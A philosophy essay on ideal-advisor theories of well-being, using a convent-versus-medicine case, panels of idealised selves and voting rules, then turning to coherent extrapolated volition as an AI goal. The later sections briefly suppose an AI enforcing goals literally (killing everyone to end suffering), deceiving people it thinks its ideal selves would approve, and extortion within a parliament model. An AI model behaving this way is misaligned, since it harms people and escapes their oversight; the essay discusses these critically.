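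In the bomb case, whether the program halts is a fact that the utilitarian may get wrong, and his theory explains why that fact matters. The convent case is different because, on a full information account, the advisor's wish determines what is good for the woman. The advisor is therefore more like Enoch's watch, whose reading determines the time. Anyone who says that the advisor may err has to say what she would be wrong about.

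If the advisor could be wrong about which life is best for the woman, then that fact doesn't depend on the advisor's wish, and her wish is only good evidence of it. Some economists and philosophers hold that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them but don't constitute it, a view Fumagalli distinguishes from his own. Someone who adopts this view can accept a fallible advisor, but has given up the theory the advisor was meant to support.

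The advisor could also misremember what the lives were like. If she remembers the convent as a little warmer than it was, she is mistaken about a fact that doesn't depend on what she wants. Most of her advice would probably still be sound. Gwern's reply works well here, because most choices don't require the flawless memory that some critics demand.

Allowing the advisor to err doesn't help when her preference depends on how she weighs the nun's outlook against the doctor's, because there is no correct weighting for her to get wrong.

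### Lives with no ranking

Perhaps the right conclusion is that neither life is better. The earlier comparison with baldness suggests how to turn this into a rule. A man is definitely bald if he is bald on every reasonable way of drawing the line. Likewise:

> Life X is better for A than life Y if and only if every acceptable idealised version of A would want A to have X rather than Y.

The economist B. Douglas Bernheim defends a rule of this kind, which he says "respects choice directly". He and Antonio Rangel applied it to people whose choices vary with circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as how the options are presented. As Fumagalli explains the rule, one option is unambiguously better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available. If they sometimes choose each, and neither choice rests on a demonstrable mistake, it is indeterminate which is better for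 them.

We can apply the rule to lives using the ratings that the nun and the doctor gave earlier. Suppose the acceptable advisors are those who give the nun's outlook a weight between 0.3 and 0.5. Now add a second convent that differs from the first only in having a damp dormitory, and suppose every advisor rates life there 5 points lower.

| Life | Nun's weight 0.3 | Nun's weight 0.4 | Nun's weight 0.5 |
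| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry convent | 52 | 56 | 60 |
| Damp convent | 47 | 51 | 55 |
| Medicine | 58 | 54 | 50 |

All the advisors prefer the dry convent to the damp one, so the dry convent is better for her. They disagree about how medicine compares with each convent, so the rule doesn't rank it against either. Unranked lives needn't be equally good. If medicine were as good as the dry convent, it would be better than the damp one, but the rule doesn't rank it above the damp one.

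The rule still gives her some guidance. She shouldn't enter the damp convent if the dry one will take her, but she may choose either the dry convent or medicine. She has to be careful about changing her mind. If she gives up the dry convent for medical school, and then leaves medical school for the damp convent, neither move takes her to a life worse than the one she left, but she ends up in a life that every advisor ranks below the dry convent. She can avoid this by remembering what she has already turned down.

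Which options the rule ranks depends on which advisors the theorist accepts. If the weight must be between 0.4 and 0.5, every advisor prefers the dry convent to medicine, so the rule ranks that pair after all. If the theorist accepts an advisor who has come to think hardship is good for the soul and likes the damp dormitory best, the rule no longer ranks the two convents either.

A theorist who excludes an advisor needs a reason that doesn't already assume what is good for the woman. Bernheim sets aside choices that rest on a mistaken view of the options, so he could exclude an advisor who thought the damp dormitory was dry. A theorist who idealises to get a perfect forecast could exclude that advisor too. Neither could exclude the advisor who loves hardship, because that advisor knows exactly how damp the dormitory is. Bernheim concedes that his approach "may not be very discerning" when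 inconsistent choices are widespread (quoted in Fumagalli).

The rule still gives verdicts in easy cases, since any advisor we could take seriously would prefer Alice's day to Bob's, or water to bleach. It gives none in many difficult cases, and whether that is a fault depends on whether those choices have right answers. A woman who has spent three years deciding between the convent and medicine may believe that one of them is right for her and that choosing the other would be a terrible mistake, but if the rule is correct, neither choice would be a mistake of that kind.

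### Asking for less

Murphy (1999) notes in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that Sobel and Rosati criticize theories that require full information, and that a theory that requires less might escape their criticisms. There are several ways to weaken the requirement, and each has a drawback.

One response is to require only relevant information. Fumagalli distinguishes the *ideal* preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought from the *informed* preferences they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He thinks a theory based on ideal preferences is untenable and defends one based on informed preferences. How much a person must know can vary with the choice, so someone choosing a film needs to know less than someone choosing a religion.

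It is hard to say which information is relevant. If a fact is relevant whenever learning it would change what the woman wants, she has all the relevant information only when nothing else she could learn would change her mind. That is almost as demanding as full information. Anyone who selects the relevant facts for her needs some idea of what matters in a life. Fumagalli accepts that economists usually rely on judgements about what matters. He thinks they do so because the notion of welfare is partly evaluative, not because his theory is defective. An economist may be able to accept that, but it is a problem for Brandt, who wanted to define "good" without using any value words.

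Bernard Williams instead required only that the person have no false beliefs. This deals with the man who thinks the glass of bleach contains water, without requiring anyone to live extra lives. But it doesn't help Sobel with the pineapple he has never tasted, because he may have no beliefs about the taste. Nor does it help Sidgwick's champagne drinker, who already knows that he will feel ill.

It is also unclear what should replace a false belief. If we only remove the man's belief that the glass contains water, he has no idea what he is holding and might or might not drink it. If we replace the belief with the truth, he will put the glass down, but then we have started giving him information and have to decide how much more he should get.

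A theorist could instead have the advisor compare only the two lives the woman is choosing between. This reduces the number of lives from a trillion to two, but those two may be the convent and medicine, whose outlooks conflict as much as before. The theorist also gives up any claim about which of all her possible lives is best, and so can't use the theory to judge whether she should have considered becoming, say, a shipwright.

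Separate comparisons can also leave the advisor with circular preferences, such as preferring life A to B, B to C, and C to A. Fumagalli mentions experiments by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed the circularity. An advisor might do the same, but to notice it she would have to consider at least three comparisons together, which this proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

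### Doing without idealisation

The most drastic way to reduce these demands is to base a person's good on what she actually wants. Murphy defends this simple theory by distinguishing two ways a false belief can affect a desire. The desire may depend on the belief, as when a man wants to drink from a glass of bleach because he thinks it holds water. His basic desire is for water, so the simple theory doesn't imply that drinking the bleach would benefit him. Or the belief may only have caused the desire, as when a boy takes up chess because he wrongly believes his grandfather was a champion, then grows to love the game for itself. Murphy sees no reason to discount the boy's love of chess because it began with a mistake. Hubin's theory also starts from basic desires.

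These theories need no advisor, so none of the objections about possible lives apply to them. They don't depend on a guess about what an informed person would want, which Heathwood counts as an advantage. They also avoid a problem he takes from James Griffin. If Griffin fully appreciated caviar he might want it, but giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him, because people have to learn to like it. A theory that equates what is good for him with what his informed self would want for itself gets this wrong. Railton's advisor can avoid the mistake, and the simple theory avoids it without an advisor.

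The obvious problem is the pineapple case, in which Sobel doesn't want any pineapple but would love it. The philosopher Eden Lin answers this in "Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize" (2019). On the view he proposes, what is good for someone in a possible life depends on her attitudes in that life, not on her attitudes now or those she would have if she were informed. In the life where Sobel eats pineapple, he likes the taste while eating it, so eating it is good for him in that life. Nobody has to forecast the taste, because he experiences it in that life.

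This is an attractive way to keep what experience contributes without requiring the advisor to have the experience. It also handles the case of the deceived husband. He wants his wife to be faithful and she isn't, so his desire is unsatisfied even if he never finds out.

Some subjectivists deny that idealisation is optional. In the summary of a talk at the University of Michigan, Dale Dorsey argues that "the heart of subjectivism" requires us to idealise people's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

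On Lin's view, we also still have to compare the lives. The nun's attitudes determine how good the convent is for her as a nun, and the doctor's determine how good medicine is for her as a doctor. To say which life is better, we have to compare the strength of the nun's attitudes with that of the doctor's, which brings back the problem of whether the two women use the same scale. An addict's enthusiasm for heroin would count too, though we would have to weigh it against everything else he wanted and lost. In the case of Bykvist's prospective bride, no advisor would have to live through either the marriage she regrets or the independence she regrets, but somebody would still have to judge which regret is worse.

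## Could several judges, or a computer model, replace the single advisor?

Most versions of the theory give each person one advisor, but a person could easily have thousands. A woman who learned everything about her possible lives at twenty might want adventure above all, while the same woman, fully informed at fifty, might want children who visit. Both are idealised versions of the same person, but they would recommend different lives.

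Sobel called this the problem of "too many voices", as crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser explain in their post. They consider three replies and find a problem with each. A theorist could claim that all the advisors would agree, but this seems unlikely and would need a substantial argument. He could combine their views, but then he has to decide how much of what one advisor wants to give up for what another wants. Or he could choose the advisor from one particular moment, but this looks arbitrary.

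The least arbitrary moment is probably when she has to choose, since that is when she needs advice. Sidgwick's formula also refers to what a man would *now* desire. But then the same life could be good for her on Monday and bad on Friday only because her mood had changed. And at twenty she may care very little about being lonely at seventy, even if she knows exactly how it would feel.

### Which ideal self is really hers?

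Choosing a moment would still leave her with more than one advisor, because a person can develop in several directions from the same starting point. *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022) describes Greenie, who wants health, friends and interesting work, and wants very strongly to protect the environment. Her ideal selves include a climate scientist in New York, a marine biologist, a green-technology banker in Brussels and an eco-terrorist. Each is well informed and consistent, and has built a life around things Greenie already cares about. The eco-terrorist would horrify the gentler selves and despise their comfortable careers.

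Horne doubts that telling Greenie to listen to the ideal self most like her would identify a single advisor. Similarity could depend on how many of her present values an ideal self keeps, how strongly she holds them or how long she has had them, and several ideal selves might be equally similar to her on any of these measures. He also thinks this approach gives her present outlook too much authority, since the reason for idealising was that people are often wrong about what they want.

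Joe Carlsmith makes a more general version of this point in *On the limits of idealized values*. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you know that it would convert you too. Should your fully informed self have read it? Afterwards you would say that it had opened your eyes, but now you would call it brainwashing. If there were a truth about value that didn't depend on anyone's attitudes, we could ask which judgment was closer to it, but the theory denies that there is one.

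Someone who idealises the advisor to get an accurate forecast could reply that the advisor needs to know what an egoist's life is like, but doesn't need to become an egoist. This reply works if the novel persuades people by its style, but it is less convincing if the novel persuades them by accurately showing how pleasant an egoist's life can be, because the forecast is supposed to include that kind of information.

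### A vote, or a free choice

Horne discusses two ways to get a single answer from many ideal selves. On the democratic solution, they vote. Suppose Greenie has five ideal selves, two of them eco-terrorists and the others a climate scientist, a marine biologist and a banker. If each votes only for its own way of life, eco-terrorism wins with two votes out of five. A Borda count uses more information. With four options, each voter gives 3 points to its favourite, 2 to the next, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Suppose the eco-terrorists rank climate science second, marine biology third and banking last, and the others all rank eco-terrorism last. If the marine biologist and the banker also put climate science second, and the climate scientist puts marine biology second, the results are:

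| Way of life | First-choice votes | Borda points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eco-terrorist | 2 | 6 |
| Climate scientist | 1 | 11 |
| Marine biologist | 1 | 8 |
| Banker | 1 | 5 |

Horne suspects that such methods would tend to favour moderate options, as this one does. But the result also depends on who gets a vote. With eight eco-terrorists instead of two, eco-terrorism would beat climate science by 24 points to 23. Greenie could become an eco-terrorist in many slightly different ways, and the theory has no rule for deciding whether to count them as one voter or eight.

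Horne thinks some voting method could probably overcome the technical problems. His main objection is that Greenie would have little connection to the result. She could hardly ever work it out, and if she did, she might not care, because her ideal selves could have supported the winner for reasons that contradict one another. A theorist can answer the complaint that she couldn't work out the result by saying that he is offering a standard, not a method for making decisions. The complaint that she might not care is more serious, because a person's good was supposed to have some appeal for her.

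Horne prefers a solution modelled on trusteeship. Greenie should follow the advice of the ideal self she would choose to trust if she knew about all of them. The trustee uses its own judgement and needn't follow her present wishes, but she is completely free to choose the trustee. He compares this to how people choose role models, or turn down a powerful job because they wouldn't like the person they would have to become.

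One objection is that this gives the final choice to Greenie, the ignorant and inconsistent person whom the theory was meant to improve. Horne replies that she can make the choice because every candidate is already informed and consistent, so idealisation has nothing left to correct. That seems reasonable if she would reliably choose the same trustee. As Horne recognises, the proposal settles nothing if it is indeterminate whom she would choose. She might trust the marine biologist if she met him first, but the eco-terrorist if they met the day after an oil spill. She would choose with an ordinary human mind, so order and presentation could influence her more than they would influence an ideal advisor.

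### A panel of separate lives

crazy88 and Muehlhauser suggest a panel, adapting a "parliamentary model" by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It would work roughly like this:

1. A computer simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life.
2. Each version develops along its own path.
3. Some of the versions join a panel.
4. The members vote on what the person should do, and trade votes with one another.

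Trading lets members express how much they care about each question. One might care a great deal about whether the woman has children and very little about where she lives, while another has the opposite priorities. Each can give way on the question that matters less to them.

Each panel member lives only one life, so nobody needs amnesia to experience a first kiss as a first, and nobody has to remember dying a hundred times. The panel therefore avoids the objections to the amnesia version, and it handles the problem of too many voices with a procedure for combining them.

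But no member has lived all the lives, so none has the experience that Sobel thought necessary for comparing them. crazy88 and Muehlhauser acknowledge that members may therefore overvalue or undervalue parts of their own lives. Suppose a nun and a doctor on a panel each score both lives, the nun out of 10 and the doctor out of 100.

| | Convent | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nun's score | 9 | 5 |
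| Doctor's score | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 59 | 85 |
| Total with the nun's scores multiplied by 10 | 140 | 130 |

Adding the original scores makes medicine the better life, but converting the nun's scores to marks out of 100 makes the convent better. More generally, if we multiply the nun's scores by *k*:

> convent's lead = 4*k* − 30

The convent wins if *k* is more than 7.5. The natural-looking choice of 10 is correct only if one point out of 10 from the nun expresses as strong a preference as ten points out of 100 from the doctor. That may not be so, because the nun might give a 10 only to heaven while the doctor gives 100 to a good holiday.

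We could instead set each member's worst life to 0 and best life to 100. With only the convent and medicine to compare, the result would be a tie whenever the members disagreed. Adding a third life can break the tie. Suppose the nun gives life in prison 1 out of 10. After rescaling, she gives the convent 100 and medicine 50. If the doctor originally gave prison 0, her rescaled scores are 62.5 for the convent and 100 for medicine, and the convent wins by 162.5 to 150. If the doctor originally gave prison 40, her rescaled score for the convent falls to 25, and medicine wins by 150 to 125. The choice between the convent and medicine would depend on what the doctor thinks of prison, although nobody is suggesting that the woman go there.

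The economist's problem of comparing different people's well-being therefore also arises within one person. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard, who holds that the problem arises within a single life as much as between people and traces this view back to Sidgwick, among others. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, also treats decisions by people whose values change as a problem of aggregating selves. A reader of crazy88's post asks why a parliament should be an acceptable solution within one person when few people accept it as the final solution between people. Giving each member one vote, which here means one vote per life, avoids the need for scores but assumes that each member's wishes should count equally.

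The choice of members could matter even more. According to the post, choosing them at random could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane.

### What people would want if they knew more

crazy88 and Muehlhauser proposed their panel because they were interested in what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, compare such a machine to a genie that will enforce any moral theory with complete literalness. If someone told the genie to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If someone told it to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everybody. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that theories based on ideal preferences are a promising alternative.

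The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which suggests that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him.

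Yudkowsky then imagines asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer, how to program an AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible futures would produce Freds with different answers. Yudkowsky had already seen that a person has many idealised selves, and he distinguished three ways in which their wishes could be a poor guide:

- *Spread* means that the person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable.
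- *Muddle* means that they conflict. For example, Fred wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as he is now.

All three should make the AI more cautious, especially about causing things rather than preventing them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but may not justify encouraging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

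LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that Yudkowsky considered his essay on coherent extrapolated volition obsolete almost as soon as he published it, though he continued to develop the idea. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says the idea would be far too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI. It also says that if nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips but people would disagree about pizza toppings, an AI with this goal should prevent the first and let people choose their own pizza.

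If a woman's idealised selves can't agree about the convent, an AI can handle the disagreement well by leaving the decision to her. She still has to choose one of the two lives, even if a theory of well-being doesn't rank them.

An AI can't leave everything alone, however, and how it combines people's wishes can matter enormously. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in Bostrom's original parliament. If the members can't reach a deal, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 1 percent of them sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good. For an ordinary member, the expected value of the lottery is:

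> 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

A malicious 1 percent could threaten to create hell, which is worse than nothing, and demand control of everything in return for not doing so. A panel of one person's possible selves could have the same problem if a few of them had come to hate her.

Some recent papers on AI respond to these difficulties by setting a less ambitious goal. *Position* (2026) accepts that an AI should aim at something better than people's present choices, but objects that Yudkowsky's proposal "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". It proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because these help people achieve almost any goal. This minimum would forbid an AI from deceiving people, which an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal might do if it concluded that their idealised selves would approve. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to help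 people flourish without assuming that their flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions the assumption that a coherent set of values exists to be discovered. These proposals would let an AI give the woman honest information about convents without first working out which life is best for her.

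### Defining the good and estimating it

crazy88 and Muehlhauser argue that some objections to ideal advisors matter less for AI. An ideal advisor theory defines what is good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. An AI that extrapolates her wishes only has to find out what is good for her with reasonable accuracy. A nurse can use a thermometer that is wrong by a tenth of a degree, but nobody could define temperature as whatever that thermometer reads.

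A panel of judges helps with the objections about incomplete experience. If a doctor on the panel slightly underrates convent life because she has never lived it, the panel's advice may still be good enough. It also doesn't matter much if the panel gives no answer in a few very close cases.

But we can't tell whether the panel's estimate is close until we know what a perfect answer about the woman's life would be. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chess in a comment on crazy88's post. Telling a programmer that a computer should make "good moves" doesn't help her. Once she has defined a winning position, she can say what perfect play would be, and then write a program that approximates it.

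If the perfect answer is what a person's ideal advisor would want, we still have to say which advisor. If it is something else, such as how much pleasure a life contains, the panel's wishes are only evidence of it. Muehlhauser and crazy88 don't say which they mean. Yudkowsky can less easily choose the second, because Arbital describes a companion theory on which a person's word "right" refers to what her extrapolated self would want. An AI might only approximate that, but disagreement among her extrapolated selves would still be a problem for the definition.

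### A model that doesn't live the lives

Yudkowsky's own alternative is an AI that would build an abstract model of how the woman makes decisions, separate her values from her beliefs, and replace her beliefs with more accurate ones. It would then predict what her possible lives would be like, without an advisor having to live them, and judge them by her present values, as he recommended in the heroin case.

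The model doesn't need amnesia, because predicting one life doesn't distort its prediction of the next. Another commenter complains that Sobel's objections assume an advisor too much like a human being, who might go mad. That is a fair complaint about madness and carry-over between lives, but a program without those problems would still need a way to weigh the nun's outlook against the doctor's.

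It may be impossible to separate her values cleanly from her beliefs. Carlsmith points out that humans don't have a slot in their heads that contains their goals. Suppose the woman recoils from convents. She may believe they are cold and unhappy places, she may hate obedience, or a nun may have been cruel to her when she was seven. The AI can correct the belief and keep the hatred of obedience, but how it should treat the effects of the cruelty is unclear. Yudkowsky accepts that it isn't trivial to get a coherent set of wishes from an accurate model of a messy human mind.

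The AI also has to evaluate conscious experiences without having any itself, and he concedes that he has no good idea how it could do this. He compares the problem to modelling how things get wet without modelling any water. The AI is like Mary in her black-and-white room, who could predict that a woman would gasp on first seeing red but wouldn't know what seeing red is like.

Predicting the woman's reaction may be enough for a choice like whether to try durian. It helps less with the choice to enter a convent, because she might be equally glad of her choice whether she became a nun or a doctor. She may not be able to choose between the two using her present values, and her later selves would disagree.

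### Could the simulations be people?

The AI could make its simulations more detailed, perhaps until the simulated nun felt what a real nun would feel. But then it might have created a person. crazy88 and Muehlhauser mention this as a possible problem for their panel, and Yudkowsky insists that his model be abstract for the same reason.

A commenter on the post quotes a passage from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which advanced civilisations can predict most things with equations but sometimes get useful answers only by simulating individuals who hope and suffer. Many of their people think that switching off such a simulation would be genocide. Some therefore avoid creating simulated people, while others create them only if they intend to keep the simulation running indefinitely.

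Nobody knows whether a simulated brain would have experiences. If it wouldn't, a simulated nun would have no more idea than Mary of what her life is like, and the panel couldn't supply the knowledge that Sobel thought descriptions left out. If simulated brains would have experiences, the panel could supply that knowledge, but only by having somebody live each life. A thousand simulated lives of eighty years would contain 80,000 years of experience, and people would spend many of those years living bad lives so that the original woman could avoid them.
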